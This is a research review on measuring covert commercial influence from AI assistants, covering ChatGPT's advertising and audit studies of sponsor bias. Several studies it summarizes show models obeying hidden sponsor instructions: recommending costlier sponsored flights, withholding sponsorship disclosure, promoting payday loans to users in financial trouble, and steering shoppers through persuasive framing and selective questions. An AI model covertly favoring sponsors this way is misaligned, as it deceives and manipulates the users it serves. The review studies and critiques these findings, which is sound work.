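# Measuring covert belief and purchase influence from commercially optimized language models

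## What is covert commercial influence, and what does measuring it require?

Covert commercial influence is an effect on a person's beliefs or choices whose commercial source the person does not recognize. AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT may be a new source of it, because companies that run them now earn money from advertisers and sellers. Suppose a user asks an assistant which mattress to buy for a sore back. The assistant recommends one brand's foam mattress and gives some sensible reasons, and the user orders it.

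Nobody can tell from this exchange whether commercial interests shaped the answer. The assistant may have named that brand because most reviewers like it, or because the assistant's operator has a commercial reason to promote it, which would make it a sponsored product, labeled or not. The answer could be worded identically in both cases. The order also doesn't prove that the answer changed anything, since the user may have been leaning toward that brand for weeks. Settling either point requires comparing what happened with the answer the same assistant would have given without any commercial shaping, and the purchase the same user would then have made. The commercial version is the assistant as shaped by a seller's or platform's interest, and the neutral version is the same assistant without that shaping.

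### How commerce can reach a user

The most familiar route for commercial influence is a labeled ad shown with the answer. In ChatGPT, the ad sits below the response and includes the advertiser's name, a headline and an image. *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, OpenAI's guide for advertisers, describes a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" for the space. A bid counts for more when the ad suits the conversation, and the winner pays roughly what it took to beat the runner-up. Advertisers can pay per view or per click, and OpenAI suggests a starting bid of $3 to $5 a click.

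Paid placement takes effect earlier, before the model writes its answer. When asked a shopping question, an assistant often searches product data (prices, descriptions, reviews) and bases its answer on the results. If sellers can pay to rank higher in those results, the model answers as usual, but from a list already reordered by payment. The user sees the mattress and its price but has no way to see that the seller paid.

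A seller's interest can also enter a model's answers through a hidden instruction. Operators routinely put their own text before a user's conversation, and they could include a line telling the model to favor a certain brand whenever mattresses come up. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdSteer*, list this among several ways to put sponsored content in the answer itself, but object that it gives poor control because the model may leave out or alter the brand name. Their own method needs no instruction. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a list of probabilities. Once the model has written the first tokens of an advertised name, AdSteer multiplies the probability of the tokens that would complete it by e<sup>b</sup>, where b is the strength of the push, and rescales the list so that it still sums to one. With b = 2, a continuation that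 had a 20% chance rises to about 65%. Because AdSteer can only amplify a name the model has already begun to write, it is a gentler intervention than an order to promote a brand. It scored 14.1% higher on average than the strongest earlier methods on a benchmark for ads in generated text, which rates the responses but does not measure whether readers would buy more.

Training is the hardest route to detect. A company can record which answers precede a click, a purchase or a return visit, and adjust the model to make similar answers more likely. If confident praise of expensive mattresses draws more clicks, training makes such praise more common, even though nobody has chosen a brand or written an instruction. Training a model to favor particular sponsors is less practical. Lin and colleagues describe one such method, which balances ad revenue against user experience, and note that the model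 needs retraining whenever the catalog of ads changes. A general reward for clicks doesn't require this retraining.

Of these routes, only the labeled ad is visible to users, and only if they notice the label. The other three produce recommendations that look ordinary. They can also combine, for instance when a model trained on purchases searches a list in which sellers have paid for their rank.

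### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI adopted advertising after some public reluctance. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026). In December 2025, the news site The Information reported that the company was considering either labeled ads in separate modules or sponsored content inside the replies. AdGuard's *ChatGPT is rolling out ads*, a post from a maker of ad-blocking software, relays the example of a question about mascara that could bring up an ad for Sephora. OpenAI chose the separate modules, announced a test on January 16, 2026, and began showing ads on February 9 to adults in the United States on the Free and low-priced Go plans.

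OpenAI's ad business grew quickly. By August 31 ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by October 21 ads had reached 89 countries and over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, and it puts ChatGPT's audience at more than 1.2 billion people a week. The revenue targets are $2.5 billion for 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). OpenAI has also moved from charging only for views to charging for clicks, which ties its revenue to what users do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click*.

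OpenAI's central promise throughout has been that ads "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you," as its launch announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), put it. OpenAI's help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, gives the fullest version, stating that ads run on separate systems from the chat model, that advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" responses, and that by default ChatGPT cannot see the ads shown to a user. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the ad system turns the conversation into search queries, finds matching ads, and has a language model nominate candidates. An auction then sets the placement and price, and a different model writes a neutral introduction to the ad. On this account, information flows from the conversation to the ads but not from the ads back into the answer.

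If the description is accurate, an advertiser could not buy a sentence in the reply, and the model could not adapt its advice to the ad underneath. But the promise concerns ads and advertisers, and two of the other routes require neither. On training, OpenAI adds that "we don't optimize for time spent" and that it puts user trust ahead of revenue, but it does not mention clicks or purchases. It also said in the launch post that it optimizes answers for what is "most helpful to you," though how much that excludes depends on how the company measures helpfulness.

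OpenAI covers product recommendations in a separate statement, which has changed. In April 2025, OpenAI said it took no payment for product placement and earned no commission on purchases, TechSpot reported. In late October 2026, its help page on product results, *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, still described them as "selected independently" and not "influenced by any OpenAI partnerships." OpenAI deleted both assurances in November, as Schwartz (2026) pointed out in *ChatGPT Product Results May Be Influenced By OpenAI Partnerships*. OpenAI now says only that product results "are not ads" and describes how ChatGPT selects them.

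Schwartz's headline fairly describes what is now possible, but the edit is weak evidence that anything has happened. Both versions list the same factors for how OpenAI chooses products, and payment is not among them. For ranking merchants, OpenAI names availability, price, quality and whether the merchant is the maker or main seller. The edit did remove the commitment. A partnership is not an ad, so OpenAI could now favor a partner's products without violating the wording of any remaining promise. A milder possibility is that better data helps a product appear, even if nobody sells rankings. Stores on the Shopify platform already have their product data in ChatGPT, while other merchants can apply to send a feed.

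Yesilyurt (2026), a commentator who tracked shopping prompts, found in *ChatGPT is giving out Black Friday coupon codes* that the separate row of products had become about half as common since mid-October. Single product cards inside the text had replaced it, with about four per answer. These cards are not ads by OpenAI's definition. A user who has learned to expect commercial content in a labeled box below the reply would have little reason to ask how the cards got there.

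In September 2026 OpenAI also began testing Sponsored Agents, which let users who click an ad chat with an agent sponsored by a business (OpenAI, *Reimagining advertising with AI*). These agents exist only in a commercial version, and OpenAI's promise about ChatGPT's own answers does not cover them. Google said in January 2026 that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*). According to AdGuard, Google and the AI search company Perplexity were already running labeled ads separately from generated replies.

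These are all companies' statements about their own systems, and checking them from outside raises problems of access, discussed later. Even if the companies kept every promise, we would not know how the ads, product cards and sponsored agents affect the people who read them.

### What it means for an answer to cause a purchase

An answer caused a purchase if the same person would have done something else without it. Statisticians write Y(1) for what a person does after seeing the commercial version and Y(0) for what that person would do after seeing the neutral one. If buying the sponsored mattress is coded as 1 and not buying it as 0, the effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), which is 1 if the commercial version produced the purchase, 0 if it made no difference and −1 if it put the person off. Only one of the two outcomes ever occurs, and the other, called the counterfactual, can't be determined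 from data about that person alone.

Comparing the purchases of ChatGPT users who see ads with those of users who don't would not isolate the effect of the ads, because the two groups could buy differently for other reasons. Plus and Pro subscribers see no ads, but they pay for the service and probably differ from free users in income and habits, both of which affect what mattress a person buys. Free users can also turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages, so the ones who do are people who mind ads more than they mind limits.

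Random assignment gets around the difficulty. A computer assigns each user at random to either a group that gets the commercial version or a holdout group that doesn't. Because assignment doesn't depend on income, back pain, brand loyalty or any other trait, the two groups are similar on average, even in traits nobody thought to measure. The holdout's behavior can therefore stand in for what the treated group would have done without the commercial version. The difference between the two group averages estimates the average of Y(1) − Y(0), but not the effect on any single person.

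Lift is that difference. Suppose 300 of 10,000 users who get the commercial version buy the sponsored mattress, and 240 of 10,000 users in the holdout also buy it. The rates are 3.0% and 2.4%, so the lift is 0.6 percentage points, or 25% of the holdout's rate. Both figures are correct, but the second sounds much larger. A seller who credited the assistant with every sale in the commercial group would count 300. The experiment estimates a net gain of about 60, subject to chance variation, and cannot identify those 60 buyers. The conversion figures that OpenAI gives advertisers count purchases and other actions that follow an ad, so like the 300, they can include purchases that would have happened anyway.

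The experiment also needs a neutral version to give to the holdout. An operator can make one quickly by hiding an ad or deleting an instruction. This is harder if the influence came from training, because someone then has to train a second model without the reward for clicks, or find an older one that is otherwise similar enough.

### Tilt, effect and harm

Each of three easily confused claims needs its own evidence: that the assistant favors sponsors, that it is manipulating people, and that people are worse off.

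An assistant's answers are tilted if the commercial version favors the sponsored product more than the neutral version does. Because tilt is a property of the answers, testing for it requires no human subjects. A researcher puts the same questions to both versions and counts how often each one recommends the product, repeating each question many times because a language model's wording varies from run to run. Experiments of this kind have found tilted answers in some models (see the next section).

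Effect is a property of people, and the tilt of an answer doesn't determine it. A heavily tilted answer has no effect if the user ignores it or had already chosen that brand, and a neutral answer with a labeled ad under it may still sell mattresses. Purchases and beliefs therefore need their own randomized comparison, which a few studies have made for purchases. To show that an effect was covert, a study must also find out whether people recognized the commercial source. Complaints and trust scores are poor evidence of this, because influence that people failed to notice would leave trust scores steady. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that its ads had had "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that few users dismissed them, which suggests that the ads caused little annoyance but doesn't show whether people noticed being influenced. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*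 (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) presents an outside analysis of who is exposed, which can help researchers decide where to look for an effect but can't show whether people recognized the commercial source.

Lift alone does not show whether people were harmed, because judging harm requires a standard of what would have been better for them. Among the 60 extra buyers in the mattress example, some may have paid $200 more for a mattress no better than the one they would otherwise have chosen, and others may have found one that suits them. A user who bought nothing may have come away with a false belief about springs and back pain, which would not show up in purchase data. Judging harm therefore requires other evidence, such as the prices people paid, how many returned the product, how independent testers rate it, or what buyers think of their choice once they learn who stood to gain from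 it.

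## Do language models favor sponsors in their answers?

Most of the language models that researchers have tested favor a sponsor when a hidden instruction encourages them to, even if the sponsored product costs about twice as much. The researchers wrote these instructions themselves, so the results show how models respond to commercial instructions but not whether any company has used one on its customers.

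The usual test is a matched-prompt audit. A researcher writes two prompts that differ in only one detail, such as which of two mattress brands is the sponsor, and compares how often the model recommends each brand. The researcher swaps the sponsor because the model may prefer one brand regardless of sponsorship. If it recommends brand A in 70% of answers when A is the sponsor and in 45% when B is, the swap changed the rate by 25 points. The same design can test whether the user's identity affects the recommendations, by changing a line about the user's job or income and keeping the products fixed.

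An audit has to run each prompt many times, but *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) notes that nobody had published guidance on how many. With a hundred runs, sampling error is about 10 percentage points either way for a rate near 50%, so detecting a small bias takes many more.

### When an instruction favors a sponsor

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, set out seven ways in which a company's interest can conflict with a user's. An assistant might:

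- recommend the more expensive of two equal products
- bring up a sponsor after the user has chosen another seller
- slant its description of the products
- keep quiet about the sponsorship
- hide a flaw in the sponsored product
- refer the user to a paid service for a task it could do itself
- recommend a sponsor that is likely to harm the user

In their main test, Wu and colleagues had 23 models act as a flight-booking assistant. A hidden instruction encouraged but did not require the models to favor certain airlines, which were drawn at random for each trial. The model then had to choose between an expensive sponsored flight and a cheaper unsponsored one. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

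Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Rewording the instruction made no significant difference. Telling the models to serve only the customer lowered the rate for many of them, but the rates for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini were often still above 90%.

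The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users whose job and circumstances suggested wealth, averaging 64.1% of the time, compared with 48.6% for users who seemed poor. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and only 2 for Claude 4.5 Opus.

That gap is hard to interpret because the sponsored flight was always the expensive one. Drawing the airlines at random rules out a preference for a particular brand, but a model might also suggest a pricier flight to a rich traveler with no sponsor involved. Wu and colleagues tried to separate the influences with a regression in which

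log-odds of recommending the sponsor = α − β × (extra price ÷ user's wealth) + γ × commission.

Here α is the model's baseline leaning, β its sensitivity to the user's budget and γ its sensitivity to the company's earnings. Most models responded to the budget but responded less consistently to the commission. A model that factored in the company's profit should have responded to the commission, so much of the wealth gap may reflect assumptions about what rich people want.

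The other conflicts produced more direct evidence of concealment. When a user asked to book a particular unsponsored airline, Grok 4.1 Fast brought up the sponsored alternative every time, and GPT-5.1 did so in 81% to 94% of trials, depending on the condition. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight. Among answers that mentioned the sponsored flight, an average of 65% did not disclose the sponsorship and 21% left out the price. Claude 4.5 Opus, which was among the least likely to recommend the expensive flight, almost never disclosed the sponsorship when it brought up the alternative.

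Ten models also received a math problem and encouragement to promote study services. All of them tried to solve the problem themselves every time, though Grok 4.1 Fast added a plug for a sponsor in 47% of answers and GPT-5.1 in none. In the last test, the user was in financial trouble and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost. Nine of the ten models suggested these loans in at least 60% of answers, even though the instruction was to promote them only when necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus suggested them in 1% of answers or less.

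### Does the result hold up?

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models (models anyone can download) and two older OpenAI models. Their first attempt gave badly wrong results because of coding choices that the original paper's description had left open. Like Wu and colleagues, they used a second language model as a judge to label the answers. They limited it to 64 tokens, and a judge that reasons before answering used them all before reaching a verdict. The sponsored rate came out at 4.7%, when the original results implied about 65%. The program also stored blanks for some models' answers because it didn't read the data field containing them. In other cases, the judge had access to a model's private reasoning and counted the word "sponsoring" there as disclosure to the user. Measured concealment fell to 3%, against about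 96% in the original.

With these errors fixed, the main result held. The ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average, with individual models ranging from 17% to 81%. The two OpenAI models recommended it in 53.0%. All ten open-weight models favored the sponsor more with wealthy users, although the gap was statistically significant in only three. For GPT-3.5, raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate of sponsored recommendations by about 80 percentage points, while raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed it by at most 7 points.

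Maier and colleagues also highlight that their regression's intercept (0.81) is close to the original one (0.86), but this means little because their intercept describes a user of average wealth in their test, while α in the original formula describes a case where price and commission play no part.

The measured sponsored rate depended heavily on the choice of judge. On the same 1,000 replies, three judges put the rate at 47%, 65% and 71%. A single percentage from such an audit therefore deserves caution. Comparisons between prompts are more reliable if the same judge labels the replies to both.

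Maier and colleagues then tried four short requests that a user could add to the question, none longer than thirty tokens.

| Request added by the user | Sponsored rate, ten open-weight models | Sponsored rate, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel advisor | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favor sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
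| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The request for a table nearly eliminated the effect, but it also included an instruction to pick the cheapest flight, which worked almost as well without a table. The request to disregard sponsorship is more informative because it gives no rule for choosing a flight, so it is close to a neutral version. With that request, the rate still fell to 3.7%, which suggests that the hidden instruction, rather than a general tendency to recommend expensive flights, caused most of the sponsored recommendations.

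Maier and colleagues stress harmful products as an exception. Without any added request, the open-weight models promoted payday loans in 958 of 1,000 trials and the OpenAI models in all 200. A program counted promotions by searching for lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan," so a warning against such loans would also count. The team read 30 replies and estimated the overcount at below 2%. That sample is too small to support such a precise estimate, though the true promotion rate is surely high. They argue that people in financial distress can't comparison-shop, so safety training is their only protection. That may be right, but the team tested the added requests only on flights, so nobody knows whether a request to disregard sponsors would have reduced the promotion of payday loans.

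### Influence through the choice of question

An assistant can also steer a user through the questions it asks before recommending anything. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, gives an example with two pairs of headphones. Pair B is more comfortable, pair A is better on another feature, and their battery life is equal. If B is the sponsor's product, the assistant can ask, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" A user who cares most about A's strong point will truthfully answer "comfort," because the question leaves that point out. A recommender that has no information about the sponsorship then picks B.

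Li tested whether a language model's choice of question can favor a sponsor, using 40 simulated cases with invented products and simulated users whose preferences were fixed in advance. One language model wrote the questions, and a separate recommender saw only the products, the question and the answer. The recommender chose the sponsored product in 40% of cases after a neutral question and in 70% after a question designed to leave out the rival's strength. Compared with the neutral question, the designed question left 12 simulated users with a worse product and none with a better one.

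A milder instruction told the questioner that the platform profits from one product but asked it to stay helpful. This changed no choices. The harmful questions appeared only when Li explicitly ordered them. All the products followed one simple template, and no real shoppers took part. The experiment shows that this kind of steering can work, but not that assistants do it on their own.

It also exposes a gap in the usual audits. A judge model rated the final recommendation consistent with the conversation in all 20 targeted cases it checked, including five in which the user had lost out noticeably. When asked whether the question had covered the relevant tradeoff, the same judge flagged all 20. An audit that sends one message and records one recommendation would miss the question entirely.

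### Can training on sales tilt answers by itself?

All of these tests depend on an instruction. A company that trains its model on clicks or purchases doesn't need one, but the evidence on this kind of training is less direct.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon. For each product, a model wrote two pitches, and 20 simulated shoppers, played by another language model, chose between them. One training method taught the model to imitate the winning pitches, and another also taught it to predict the shoppers' reasons. El and Zou then used a judge to look for claims that the product description didn't support. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the description didn't mention silicone.

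False claims became more common but stayed rare. With the imitation method, the share of pitches containing them rose from 0.91% to 1.43% for Qwen and from 2.28% to 2.41% for Llama. The other method raised Llama's rate to 2.60%. El and Zou's headline figures, a 6.3% gain in sales and a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, come from different training methods. Qwen also had the largest relative increase in false claims but almost no gain in sales, so the link between selling and deceiving is weaker than it appears from those figures. Llama's gains in persuasion carried over to human participants, who said the trained model's description would make them more likely to buy in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

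Developers can also train a model on clicks from real customers. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta model that rewrites advertisers' text. The team collected past ads that differed only in wording, trained a scoring model to predict which wording drew more clicks, and then trained the writing model to earn high scores. They would have preferred to use purchases, but these were too rare to give a clear signal. In a ten-week experiment in 2024, they randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either this model or one that only imitated good ads. The click rate was about 3.3% with the new model and 3.1% with the other, a relative gain of 6.7%. The experiment did not test whether the text became less accurate.

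Both models wrote copy for a seller, so neither had to choose between brands for a user. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) comes closer to that situation. It trains a shopping assistant on real sessions that ended in a purchase and rewards it for recommending what the customer bought. The method has no built-in preference for sponsors, but it leaves out sessions without a purchase, so the assistant has no examples in which the best advice was to buy nothing. None of these studies tested whether such training makes an assistant favor particular sellers.

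### Can software spot an ad inside an answer?

If programs could recognize sponsored text, users would not need a neutral version for comparison. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on 32,727 answers from AI search engines, after language models had inserted ads into about a third of them. They then rewrote the ads in the test set in new styles, as an advertiser might to avoid an ad blocker. Some ads were open and enthusiastic, while others mentioned a product discreetly and gave a practical reason for it.

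Quiet, practical ads were the hardest to detect, especially when newer language models wrote them. A small detector called MiniLM found 93.8% of ads in the original style but only 62.7% of these. A random forest, a simple method that could easily run on a phone, fell from 91.4% to 43.0%. The best detector, which labels each token as part of an ad or not, fell only from 99.8% to 98.9%.

The best detector's figures are impressive, but the test used only synthetic ads, each added as a passage to a finished answer. If a seller pays for a higher rank in the search results, the model may write an ordinary answer with no added passage to detect. The wording also can't show whether anyone paid for a recommendation, because an unpaid one could read the same.

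### From test prompts to real accounts

Laboratory tests may also miss what real customers get. OpenAI shows ads only to logged-in adults on certain plans, and a company could restrict a hidden instruction in the same way. Researchers who query a model through its developer interface would then never trigger it. As *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026) points out, a consumer chat product can also draw on account data and earlier messages, whereas audits often just state the user's traits in the prompt.

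Paid content can also enter through outside tools. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) examined 101,363 public servers that assistants can call for information such as product listings. Only 0.57% of the servers showed evidence of advertising, but of the 6,499 ads collected, 9.3% were explicitly labeled as sponsored. When an ad arrives unlabeled, the assistant has no label to pass on to the user. An audit that supplies its own product list would miss ads that arrive through these servers.

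Simulated accounts get closer to real use. Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa created 91 of them to study ChatGPT's ads and found that lower-income profiles were more likely to see one, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) had a language model operate 1,120 accounts on the social network X. Accounts with the same persona followed the same behavioral instructions but could differ in the age, gender or location shown to the platform, so the researchers could trace differences in what the accounts saw to that trait. The average effects were mostly near zero, but averaging hid effects that went in opposite directions for different personas.

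The same design could test whether a chatbot recommends more expensive mattresses to accounts that look wealthy. It could not compare a chatbot's commercial version with a neutral one, because an outsider cannot switch off a hidden instruction or undo the model's training.

Outside evidence so far doesn't clearly show that ChatGPT favors sponsors in its answers. Pouryousef and colleagues know of only one audit of ads in a deployed chatbot, which found that ChatGPT's ads appeared below the answer and separate from its text. The search-marketing firm SE Ranking found that ChatGPT also cited the advertiser as a source in its answer in 3.63% of ad placements, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows*. That low figure is consistent with OpenAI's promise that ads don't affect answers, but confirming the promise would require knowing how often ChatGPT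 would cite the same companies if they weren't advertising.

Even with full access to both versions, an audit would measure only how much the answers favor sponsors, not how this affects what people believe or buy.

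## Do sponsored answers change what people buy?

People often choose the product an assistant promotes, at least when the model is instructed to sell it and the choice costs them nothing. In a large experiment from early 2026, 61% of shoppers picked a sponsored book after chatting with a model told to promote it, compared with 27% when the model described every book neutrally.

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) showed that a conversational model could shift shoppers' preferences. But the early experiments used two-way choices or tightly controlled tasks, so they did not show what would happen in a shop with thousands of products.

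### A shop with random sponsors

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) built a shop with a catalog of 5,495 Kindle titles, averaging $7.40 each. They asked 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read ebooks to choose a book, which participants expected to receive afterward. Without telling participants, the researchers used a program to randomly mark one in five of the displayed books as sponsored.

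Because the marking was random, sponsored books were no better or worse on average than the others. A reader with strong tastes who ignored all promotion would still land on a sponsored book 20% of the time, so a rate reliably above 20% shows that the promotion worked. (Random choice of sponsor can also serve as an audit method for real assistants.)

Each participant used one of five versions of the shop:

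- a search page with two sponsored books at the top of every ten results
- a chatbot that showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first, and described them all neutrally
- the same chatbot with an instruction to persuade the user to choose the sponsored book
- the persuading chatbot with "Sponsored" labels and an advance warning that it would promote some products
- the persuading chatbot with a further instruction to hide its intent

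A computer also randomly assigned each chat user to one of five models: Qwen3 235b, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2.

After each person chose a book, the researchers offered them $1 in place of it. They also asked whether the person had noticed any bias or promotion and, if so, which books the system had favored. Then they explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored, and repeated the offer. The detection score in the table is the share of the books a person named that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed nothing scored zero.

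| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Kept the book over $1 | Kept it after the debriefing | Reported bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 33.1% | 31.8% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chat, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 30.3% | 27.0% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuading chat | 61.2% | 37.6% | 32.4% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chat, labels and warning | 55.5% | 38.7% | 33.8% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
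| Persuading chat, concealed | 40.7% | 38.2% | 33.0% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Salvi and colleagues emphasize that persuasion nearly tripled the rate from the search page. The comparison with the neutral chat is more informative because both chatbots showed the sponsored book first and differed only in their instructions. Persuasion raised the rate by 34.4 percentage points over the neutral chat, a 128% increase.

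Placement alone had little effect. The search page's 22.4% is statistically indistinguishable from chance, and the neutral chat's 26.8% is only modestly above it. This suggests that selling the top spot in an assistant's product list would influence purchases much less than a hidden instruction. However, the neutral chatbot had to describe all five books evenly, and a real assistant might write more about whichever came first.

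All five models were persuasive, with rates in the plain persuasion version ranging from 47.6% for GPT-5.2 to 67.9% for Claude Opus 4.5. None of the differences between models was statistically significant, and Salvi and colleagues conclude that the current generation of models shares the ability. But the experiment had only about 80 people per model in each version, so it could easily have missed real differences of 15 or 20 points.

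Claude's high rate does not necessarily conflict with Wu and colleagues' finding that the same model recommended an expensive sponsored flight in only 28% of trials. The sponsored flight was a bad deal for the user, while a randomly chosen book was as likely to suit the reader as any other. A model that rarely recommends an overpriced product may still promote a reasonable one very effectively.

### Did people notice, and did labels help?

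Only 22.3% of people who used the persuading chatbot reported any bias, but on average 80% of the books those people named were sponsored. The detection score of 17.9% is therefore low mainly because so few people suspected anything. Some people would have suspected bias anyway, since about 11% reported it in the search and neutral chat versions, where they identified the sponsored books little better than by guessing. The concealed version's rate of 14.6% is not reliably higher than that 11%.

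The instruction to persuade raised the share of people who chose a sponsored book without noticing bias by at least 12 percentage points, apart from sampling error. A low detection score alone doesn't show that the influence was covert, because the people who noticed could be the same people who chose sponsored books. In the persuading chat, 61.2% chose a sponsored book and 22.3% reported bias. Even if everyone who reported bias also chose a sponsored book, 61.2 − 22.3 = 38.9% of the group chose one without noticing any bias. In the neutral chat, at most 26.8% could have done so.

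The same subtraction gives 26.1% for the concealed version, slightly below the neutral chat's maximum. Covert influence is very likely there too, but the totals alone can't prove it. Concealment also cut the rate of sponsored choices from 61.2% to 40.7%.

With labels and an advance warning, the rate fell by only 5.7 points. The drop was not statistically significant (95% interval from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8), and the data are equally consistent with a moderately useful label and a useless one. Salvi and colleagues also ran the labeled version in February, two weeks after finishing the unlabeled one, so the comparison was not fully randomized. It is safer to conclude that labels left most of the effect in place, since 55.5% is still far above 20%.

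Only 39.9% of people in the labeled version reported bias, although the researchers had warned all of them. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but didn't connect them to the chatbot's arguments. Alternatively, some people may have noticed the promotion but not considered it bias, because the shop had disclosed it. If so, the question partly measured whether people felt unfairly treated. A study of covert influence would do better to ask participants who stood to gain from the recommendation.

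People can also miss a label entirely. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested a chatbot with no ads, unlabeled ads or labeled ads on 179 people, using either GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5. In the versions with ads, the system inferred each user's interests from the conversation and worked a relevant product into its answers about eight times per conversation on average. Participants spent about half an hour on tasks such as planning meals or writing a story. In the labeled version, a small "Sponsored" link appeared at the bottom right of each answer that contained an ad, and about half the participants said they hadn't noticed it.

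Most participants who got ads noticed products or brands in the answers, but fewer recognized them as advertising. One said, "I felt like it was just giving suggestions." Participants rated the chatbot with hidden ads as more credible and helpful than the one without ads. But when GPT-4o graded answers to a standard set of questions, it gave the version with ads lower scores in every category.

When Tang and colleagues labeled the ads, people trusted the chatbot less and found it more intrusive. In the book experiment, labels barely changed what people chose. The two results are compatible because someone may trust an assistant less and still take its suggestion. Tang and colleagues measured opinions of the chatbot and did not test purchases, though 27 participants asked it about the products it had advertised. Each of the three versions had only about 60 users, and ads appeared in every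 answer where the product was even slightly relevant. Users might find less frequent ads harder to spot.

Disclosure also failed to reduce a chatbot's influence in an experiment on investments. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. The chatbot was just as influential when the researchers presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed the bank's interest. Human advisers with a financial incentive also steered people toward the fund they promoted, but significantly less effectively.

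### Did people want the books they chose?

The $1 offer tested how much people valued their choice. If the chatbot had pushed people into books they didn't want, they should have been more likely than people in the other groups to take the money. But 37.6% of people in the persuading chat kept their book, compared with 30.3% in the neutral chat and 33.1% on the search page, and none of the differences was significant. Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence of "genuine conviction."

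That seems too strong. In every version, more than 60% of people gave up a book worth about $7 for $1. In a pilot, almost everyone took the cash when the offer was $2. Few people, then, were strongly attached to their choice, whether or not a chatbot had persuaded them. The percentages cover everyone in each group, including the 39% of users in the persuasion group who picked an unsponsored book, so they don't directly show how people valued the sponsored ones.

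The offer also roughly indicates how much of the effect would remain if there were a small cost. If people kept sponsored and unsponsored books at the same rate, about 23% of the persuaded group and 8% of the neutral group would have kept a sponsored book, a gap of 15 points instead of 34.

After the debriefing, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 points in all three persuasion versions. Salvi and colleagues call this modest, and most people stuck with their choice. But few people had kept a book in the first place. In the persuading chat, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept one switched to the cash, or about one in six, compared with about one in thirteen on the search page.

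Some of those 26 may have decided the book didn't suit them, and others may have resented the manipulation. Resentment probably explains much of the fall, because the fall was just as large in the labeled version, where people knew about the promotion from the start.

Satisfaction scores did not reflect the steering. People rated the neutral and persuading chatbots almost identically, at 4.16 out of 5, even though the choices they made with each differed by 34 points. They were also about equally confident with either chatbot that their book was a good fit.

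### How the models persuaded

Salvi and colleagues looked for eleven tactics in the models' book descriptions, six that make a book more attractive and five that make one less so. Three language models labeled every description, and a tactic counted only if all three agreed. In the plain persuasion version, the share of descriptions with superlatives and emotional language was 96 percentage points higher for sponsored books than for the others. The share that connected the book to the user's stated tastes was 65 points higher, and descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

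The models added caveats or warnings to unsponsored books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones, and gave unsponsored books flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. Claims that contradicted the catalog were rare and only 3 points more common for sponsored books, so fact-checking the answers would have caught little of the persuasion.

Which tactics worked? Salvi and colleagues estimated a regression of the form

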